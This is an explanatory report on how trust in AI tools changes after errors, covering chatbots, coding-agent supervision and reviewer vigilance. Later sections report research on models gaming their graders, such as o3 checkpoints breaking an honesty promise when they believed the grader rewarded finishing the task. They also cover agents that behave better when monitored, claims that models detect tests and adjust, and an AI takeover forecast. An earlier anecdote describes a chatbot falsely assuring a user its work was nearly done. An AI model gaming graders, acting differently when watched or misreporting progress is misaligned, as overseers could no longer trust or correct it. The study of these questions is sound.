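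The Berlin aid differed even more from the hospital and cockpit tools in how it failed. It missed faults or misdiagnosed real ones, but it never raised an alarm when nothing was wrong. Sepsis alerts, mammography marks and early terrain warnings lost people's confidence mainly through false or unneeded alarms. Since experience of one kind of failure did not protect students from another, there is little reason to assume that nurses who have answered hundreds of false sepsis alerts will get better at finding the patients the model misses.

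The tasks also limited how participants could act on their distrust. Students in the life-support experiments were told to verify the aid, had easy access to the readings and had no reason to leave early, so their distrust led to more checking. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who doubted the model could only reject it. These design choices may explain some of the apparent disagreement between the protective and disuse views. An experiment that let people follow an aid, check it, ignore it or switch it off would be a fairer test of what they do after a failure.

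None of these experiments followed the same people from a distrusted tool to an announced replacement and then through months of use. They show that a failure can lower trust within minutes, and that trust can take many successes to recover, or can fail to recover during the session when people get no feedback. They provide no estimate of how many clinicians still distrust a sepsis model three years after its replacement, or how many pilots distrust a terrain warning because of equipment they flew with decades ago. The laboratory evidence is especially limited for people who stopped using a tool after it failed, because most participants had to keep working with the aid and so kept getting chances to change their minds.

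## Chatbots and language-model assistants that make mistakes

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. Some of these replies are false, and researchers call those hallucinations. Most recent studies of chatbot users found that people relied on chatbots too readily, even after errors. This is surprising because companies replace the underlying models every few months, which could leave many people distrusting chatbots because of a version that no longer exists.

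### Advice from a chatbot that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and could change each answer afterward. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued only for right answers, only for wrong answers, or for two of each. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

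The table shows how many participants adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown after each conversation | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
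| 3: participant was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them, but the chatbot's record made no significant difference to those who did not see the answers. Experiment 3 is the more convincing test because the researchers randomly chose who saw the correct answers. In Experiment 1, about 40% of participants would have switched answers by chance because they were so unsure of their first answer.

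Experiment 4 compared a chatbot with human advisers, and all participants saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of participants who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. The advisers were right in about four fifths of those first disagreements, so blind faith doesn't explain all of the 83%. Among participants whose chatbot was right half the time, reliance fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last.

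Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than gain it. Participants lost trust only after prompt, authoritative correction, which someone asking about a diet or a job application may never get. In Experiment 2, participants rejected many of the false claims in the first four conversations but didn't become warier of the chatbot that made them.

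The experiments show that distrust can be slow to form, but they don't show how long it lasts. Each participant had only five short conversations in one session and earned nothing extra for being right. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer.

### Doubting an answer and checking it

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies of chatbots often confuse. Skepticism does not always prevent reliance. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% adopted its final answer.

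Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. In their results, a user who accepts an answer after checking it therefore often looks the same as one who accepts it without thinking.

General warnings had little effect. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how closely medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Another warning made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, as did citing sources, which makes an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

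F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026). In the survey, 89.5% felt responsible for checking chatbots' answers, but 35.5% of users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. If both figures describe the same users, at least a quarter felt responsible for checking but rarely or never checked confident-sounding answers. The survey also found that 83.9% of active users had two or more concerns about chatbots and still used them at least weekly.

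### Which errors put people off

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the intended diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

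The chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents with a tool that succeeds nine times in ten and 25 cents with one that succeeds half the time. Participants bid 18 cents too little for the best tool and 4 cents too little for the worst. Their bids fell less than the extra errors warranted, but they undervalued even a tool they had seen fail only once. Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted they could write them well.

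Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to do more damage than errors on complex ones. The average bids were 23 cents after simple errors and 25 cents after complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore lose no more users than one that fails at something difficult, although the diagram tool was not a chatbot.

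The timing and severity of an error can also affect trust. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 364 people played a military operator or a social media moderator and watched software classify 14 images. For most of them, the software wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. When the mistake came on the last image, average trust was 2.72 out of 5 after a severe mistake and 3.35 after a mild one. Only participants in the military role showed a significant drop in trust after a severe final mistake. Participants often forgave an early mistake after a run of correct results, though those in the military role found severe mistakes harder to forgive.

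Freel and colleagues asked about trust right after the last image, so participants who saw the software make a mistake on that image had no chance to see it recover. Someone who stops using a chatbot right after a serious error doesn't get that chance either. But the experiment measured only trust ratings, so it can't show whether the participants would have stopped using the software.

### Missed help and bad advice in a quiz tournament

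Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who could follow an AI's advice, reject it or stop the AI from answering. They held two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

In one part of the game, the AIs could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One AI guessed "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. They muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, often after the AI had lost them points, and too early in 18%, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game. A muted AI still made suggestions in the other part of the game, so its team could still use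 its knowledge.

In that other part, the team agreed on an answer, saw its two AIs' answers and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed correct help in 3.9% of the 998 cases in which they were wrong at first and at least one AI was right, or about 39 times. An AI misled teams in 1.7% of the 666 cases in which they were right at first, or about 11 times. These counts are approximate because the two groups of cases can't overlap, yet they total 1,664, which is more than the study's 1,440 decisions.

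The comparison makes the teams look warier than they were. In 421 of the 666 cases, the two AIs agreed, usually on the team's own correct answer, so there was nothing to mislead the team. Teams were misled only in the other 245 cases, where at least one AI was wrong, and they were misled in 4.5% of those. Teams made the two mistakes about equally often when they had a real opportunity to make each one.

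About half of the missed help came from trusting the wrong AI. In 31 cases, one AI supported the team's wrong answer while the other had the correct one, and teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of those cases. People can also fail to benefit from a good tool without distrusting it. In a medical study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

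### Users who stayed after a serious error

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Serious errors did little to change how people used chatbots if they felt chatbots had made them more capable. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using chatbots, partly because she felt one had helped her escape a religious cult.

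An American medical student noticed only after a long exchange that a chatbot had made up an important figure in its investment advice. He said the error had not made him more cautious: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Defenders of distrust want people to check more after a failure, but this student had little trust in the chatbot and kept using it without taking extra care.

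Others dealt with an error by changing products. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, a salesman switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, which solved it immediately. Because switching chatbots is so easy, people can give up on one without losing the benefits of the technology, whereas a nurse who dislikes the hospital's sepsis alert can't choose another.

Beacock and colleagues interviewed only daily users, so they would have missed anyone who had quit after a serious error. Google, which has its own chatbot, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

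### Opinions about old versions

Chatbot users often have only months to form an opinion of a model before its replacement arrives, whereas hospitals had years with the first Epic sepsis model. Jones and colleagues began their experiments with a February 2025 version of GPT-4.5 but had to use an August 2025 version of GPT-5 for the last one because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model.

The two models behaved differently when the researchers told them to be persuasive. On questions used with both, GPT-4.5 gave up its position in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. It also flattered participants less often (8% of conversations against 40%) but made misleading statements more often when defending a wrong answer (84% against 66%). A user who had learned that GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted its mistakes under pressure would have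 been wrong to expect the same of GPT-5. An opinion formed by using an older model can therefore be too harsh on a newer one in some respects and too generous in others.

Research on reliance becomes outdated in the same way. The AIs in the quiz tournament used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the chatbots available in late 2026 are.

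Surveys do not show how many people avoid chatbots because of an older version. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most people who never use them are not interested and have no plans to start soon. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, lists lack of interest, privacy and concerns about accuracy among the common reasons. Some of the accuracy concerns may be outdated, but the survey may group people who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 after a made-up answer with people who have only read about such answers.

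In other surveys, people gave reasons for avoiding AI that have little to do with errors. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* describes a survey of 1,008 people in which heavy daily use of AI had fallen by 31% in a year. Their reasons for avoiding AI included privacy, a preference for dealing with humans and fear of becoming dependent. The fall in heavy use is compatible with the increase in Tech Newsday's figures, because the number of people who use chatbots can rise while the number who use them heavily falls.

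None of these figures shows how many people tried an early chatbot and quit, or how many later returned. A survey could ask former users when they last tried one, what went wrong and whether they have tried a newer version. Companies could also check account records to see whether people who left after complaining about an error returned when a new model was released.

Users can check whether a chatbot has improved by testing it on questions whose answers they know, but, as with checking alerts, ten tries are too few to tell. Suppose the old version gets 20% of a user's questions wrong and the new one gets 5% wrong. If the user asked 50 questions and took five or fewer mistakes as a sign of improvement, the chance of misjudging either version would be less than 5%. Few individuals will go to this trouble, but a hospital or law firm could rerun the same questions after every update.

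### Lawyers and made-up citations

Lawyers have had a public warning about chatbot errors. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed sanctions over a filing with AI-fabricated citations. Blanchard and colleagues cite later cases, including one in Oregon in December 2025 and one in British Columbia in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files. Courts have treated such citations as the lawyer's failure to check, not as an excusable software error.

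The errors have continued. A public database maintained by Damien Charlotin listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide by May 14, 2026. That total doesn't show whether errors are becoming more or less common per filing, because it doesn't include the number of filings that involved AI. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. But it suggests that reading about other people's sanctions doesn't make everyone check AI output. Similarly, most of the Berlin students who had only heard that their aid could fail missed its first failure.

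Checking citations is worthwhile even if chatbots rarely make them up. If a chatbot invented 1% of its citations, independently of one another, about 18% of briefs with 20 citations would include at least one false citation. With a newer model that invented 0.1%, the share would fall to 2%, but a firm that filed 500 such briefs a year without checking would still submit about ten with a false citation. Looking up a citation takes only a few minutes. A lawyer who stopped using chatbots in 2023 also avoids these errors, but gives up any help with outlines and first drafts.

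## Overseeing more capable AI

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. A programmer describes a task, and a coding agent works on it for a few seconds to hours. The programmer can approve each action in advance, watch and interrupt, or read the finished code. Each takes attention, and an agent can produce work faster than anyone can read it, so even a programmer who distrusts the agent has to choose what to check.

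### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

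Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how many errors users missed.

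The experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on the agent after a serious failure could not have reached that number. The data therefore show how committed users supervise an agent but provide little evidence about lasting distrust.

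Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. People who defend distrust of AI would find this drop worrying, though only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which is closer to the disuse view. Within the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic sells the agent, and the success rate does not measure how much damage the remaining failures do.

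### Rising use and mixed evidence on trust

The best-known evidence that programmers are using AI more while trusting it less comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who used the tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy, and 66% complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite." Frequent small failures had made many programmers wary of the tools, but they kept using them.

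It is unclear whether trust has fallen since, because Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed the possible answers to its question about trust. It reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31%. The most popular new answer, which 48% chose, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output." Someone who said in 2025 that they somewhat distrusted AI could choose that answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks.

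Google's survey of software teams also leaves it unclear whether trust in AI-written code rose or fell. Google Cloud (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. According to TechTarget (2025), that 30% was down from 39.2% a year earlier, which suggests that trust rose. But TechTarget also reports that the share with at least some trust fell from 87.9% to 70%. The two figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so they can't both come from the same scale.

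Programmers' wariness shows more clearly in what they allow agents to do. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people in April, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in familiar areas, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Restricting an agent where mistakes are serious probably isn't disuse, since the programmer still benefits from it elsewhere.

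Wariness does not reliably lead to checking. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. If both figures describe the same people, at least 48% had doubts about the code but did not always check it. None of these surveys asked whether a particular failure had caused the wariness, or followed the same programmers from an older model to a newer one.

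### What human reviewers catch

Requiring approval for changes protects a system only if the person approving them is paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness.

To find out, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because the vendor had changed only the text on the screen. The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while an automated check blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that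 appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check did not get worse over a session.

The automated check caught nearly every command the testers caught, plus 800 that they approved. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. On these figures, a person clicking through requests adds very little to the automated check.

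The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. They were not using their own code, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. It reports a similar pattern in real sessions. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

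Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for requests to run individual commands. They may have rejected some plans merely because they didn't like them, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional substantial decision than to the fiftieth request to run a command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice will protect them only if they read the changes as they would a plan, rather than clicking through them.

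### When harmful actions become rare

As an agent improves, its reviewers may become less vigilant because they rarely see a problem, but fewer harmful actions can still get through. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones, so 4 get through. The developer then improves the agent so that only 2 in 1,000 actions are harmful, but reviewers, now less vigilant, catch only 20% of those. An average of 1.6 get through.

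The result changes if people give the agent more important work because it has improved. The table measures harm in units of one harmful action by the old agent.

| Agent and reviewers | Harmful actions per 1,000 | Share caught | Number that get through | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 20 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Improved agent, equally serious harms | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Improved agent, harms ten times as serious | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 16 |
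| Improved agent, harms ten times as serious, vigilant reviewers | 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 4 |

The improved agent does more damage than the old one if each of its harms is more than 2.5 times as serious. If its harms are ten times as serious and a tenth as common, reviewers have to go back to catching 80% of them to keep total damage at its old level.

If lasting distrust protects people, the remedy is to keep reviewers checking as errors become rare and let them practice on planted failures. A company could add 18 harmless imitations of dangerous actions to every 1,000 real ones and tell reviewers immediately when they miss one. Reviewers would then see a problem about as often as they did before errors became rare, with less than 2% more work. If that brought the catch rate back to 80%, the number of harmful actions getting through would fall from 1.6 to 0.4 per 1,000 real actions.

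Nobody has shown that practice on imitation failures works for coding agents, since Anthropic planted its commands to test people, not to train them. Seeing an aid fail in training protected the students in Berlin only against the kind of failure they had seen, so the imitations would have to be varied. They would also have to be as hard to spot as the errors a better agent still makes. Reviewers of such an agent may catch less because those errors are subtle, and practice on obvious ones would not fix that.

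If lasting distrust is mostly disuse, this checking wastes attention. At one minute per action, reviewers of the old agent spent about an hour for each harmful action caught. With the improved agent, the less vigilant reviewers would spend about 42 hours for each one caught, and vigilant reviewers more than 10. That time might be better spent testing the finished software. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who face more than they can process may accept a model's output without checking it, so requiring more checks can make each one worse.

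Distrust could also stop overseers from using AI to help with the review. Suppose a reviewer has time to read only 100 of the improved agent's 1,000 actions, and catches 80% of the harmful ones they read. If the reviewer picks actions at random, they will catch 0.16 of the 2 harmful actions on average. If an automated check picks the 100 most suspicious actions, and these include 90% of the harmful ones, the reviewer will catch 1.44 on average, nine times as many. A reviewer who refused that help because an earlier check had been poor would miss most of the harmful actions they could have caught.

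Reviewers also influence one another. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They got reliable information about the AI's quality only when they checked. When they could see others accepting answers unchecked, their overreliance score, which weighted worse errors more heavily, rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Showing them who had checked reversed the effect. The simulation assumes that people find unchecked use more attractive when others do it, so it doesn't show that real teams behave this way. If they do, a few programmers who remember an old failure and visibly keep checking could benefit a whole team.

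### Why a good record may be weak evidence

The best argument for keeping distrust is that a language model's good record may be weaker evidence of reliability than a sepsis model's. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Models of both kinds look the same as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

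In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader and its company's leaders want. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other described the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the copies behaved differently, their beliefs about what the grader and the leaders wanted must have caused the difference.

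They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% matters most for oversight because an evaluator who rewarded honesty would have seen the later version keep its promise 91% of the time and might have judged it the more honest of the two. However, these versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released or to the agents people use now. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a model may seek a grader's approval in some kinds of task but not others.

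Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models on human ratings, made a similar argument in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want, so a test may not show how they will act in use. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," and part of the problem is that training rewards high scores instead of real help. The forecast is one expert's judgment, and the case for continued distrust rests only on the more modest claim that models may behave better when they expect someone to grade them.

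A clean record is strong evidence against frequent random mistakes, but it may not show whether an agent would behave well unchecked. An agent that makes harmful mistakes at random in 1% of its actions has only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 checked actions without one, so a clean record practically rules that agent out. But an overseer might also think there is a 20% chance that the agent is working for the grader's approval. If such an agent and a well-intentioned one would each have a 90% chance of a clean record while people are checking, a clean record should leave the overseer's estimate at 20%. Silent running also helps less here than with sepsis models, because an agent that recognizes the trial as a test may change its behavior.

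Checking may also affect how the agent behaves. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. An agent that seeks the monitor's approval may behave well partly because it expects to be checked, and could behave worse if the checks stopped. This gives overseers of AI agents a reason to keep checking. Users of the older tools did not have this reason, since a sepsis model, for example, is no more accurate when a doctor checks its alerts.

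Critics of distrust can reply that general wariness doesn't help overseers decide which outputs to check. An overseer who suspects all 1,000 actions equally and can read only 100 will miss most of the harmful ones, however suspicious they are. The first Epic sepsis model had the same defect, because its alerts did not direct nurses to the right patients. This is a convincing point about how to review, but it doesn't show that the agent deserves trust. Overseers can act on their doubts without reading more by limiting what the agent may change, requiring independent tests of its work, and asking for evidence other than its own good behavior.

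The same doubts apply to AI reviewers. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of commands that people had planted, but that doesn't show how well it would catch harm by an agent that behaves well when it expects to be checked. A reviewer built from a similar model could also share the agent's blind spots. Random human checks would reveal these misses slowly, because in the example with 100 flagged actions, only about 1 in 4,500 of the actions the check lets through is harmful. Planted failures would measure the misses much faster, as long as they resemble real failures.

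### Updates that move the errors

An update can make well-aimed distrust useless. People learn where an AI tends to fail and override it there. If an update removes those errors but adds a few where the AI used to be right, users keep checking the old places and miss the new errors. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had participants decide whether to accept an AI's recommendations about simulated products. An update of this kind made the person and AI perform worse together, even though the AI had become more accurate.

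Suppose a coding agent makes 20 harmful errors in 1,000 actions, all in its 100 database changes. A programmer who has learned this checks all 100 and catches every error. After an update, the agent makes only 10 errors, 2 in database changes and 8 elsewhere. The programmer, still checking only database changes, catches the 2 but misses the other 8, so more errors get through than before even though the agent makes half as many.

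Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. If the old agent also made both of the remaining database errors, the new agent is right in 972 of the 980 cases the old one got right, a compatibility of 99.2%. Even a very compatible update can therefore cause trouble if users have stopped checking the cases where the new errors occur. Bansal and colleagues propose penalizing new errors more heavily when training an update, which may reduce overall accuracy somewhat.

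More distrust would help this programmer only if it led to checks outside the databases. Trusting the AI more would make things worse, because the programmer would stop the checks that still catch 2 errors. The programmer needs to know where errors now occur. A developer can show this by running both versions on the same tasks and listing the ones that only the new version gets wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

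Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and interrupt it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. In any situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

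The article therefore protects an overseer's right to act on distrust, whether or not the distrust is justified. It mentions automation bias but not the opposite mistake of ignoring a good tool. To keep overseers alert, a company would have to do more than warn them about automation bias, since a warning alone did little for the Berlin students.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check is required whatever the checkers think of the system. But it may add little if both people just click through the confirmations, as the testers' results with coding agents suggest.

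The article covers only high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so most coding agents fall outside it. The original law set a starting date of August 2, 2026, for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2027, for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.
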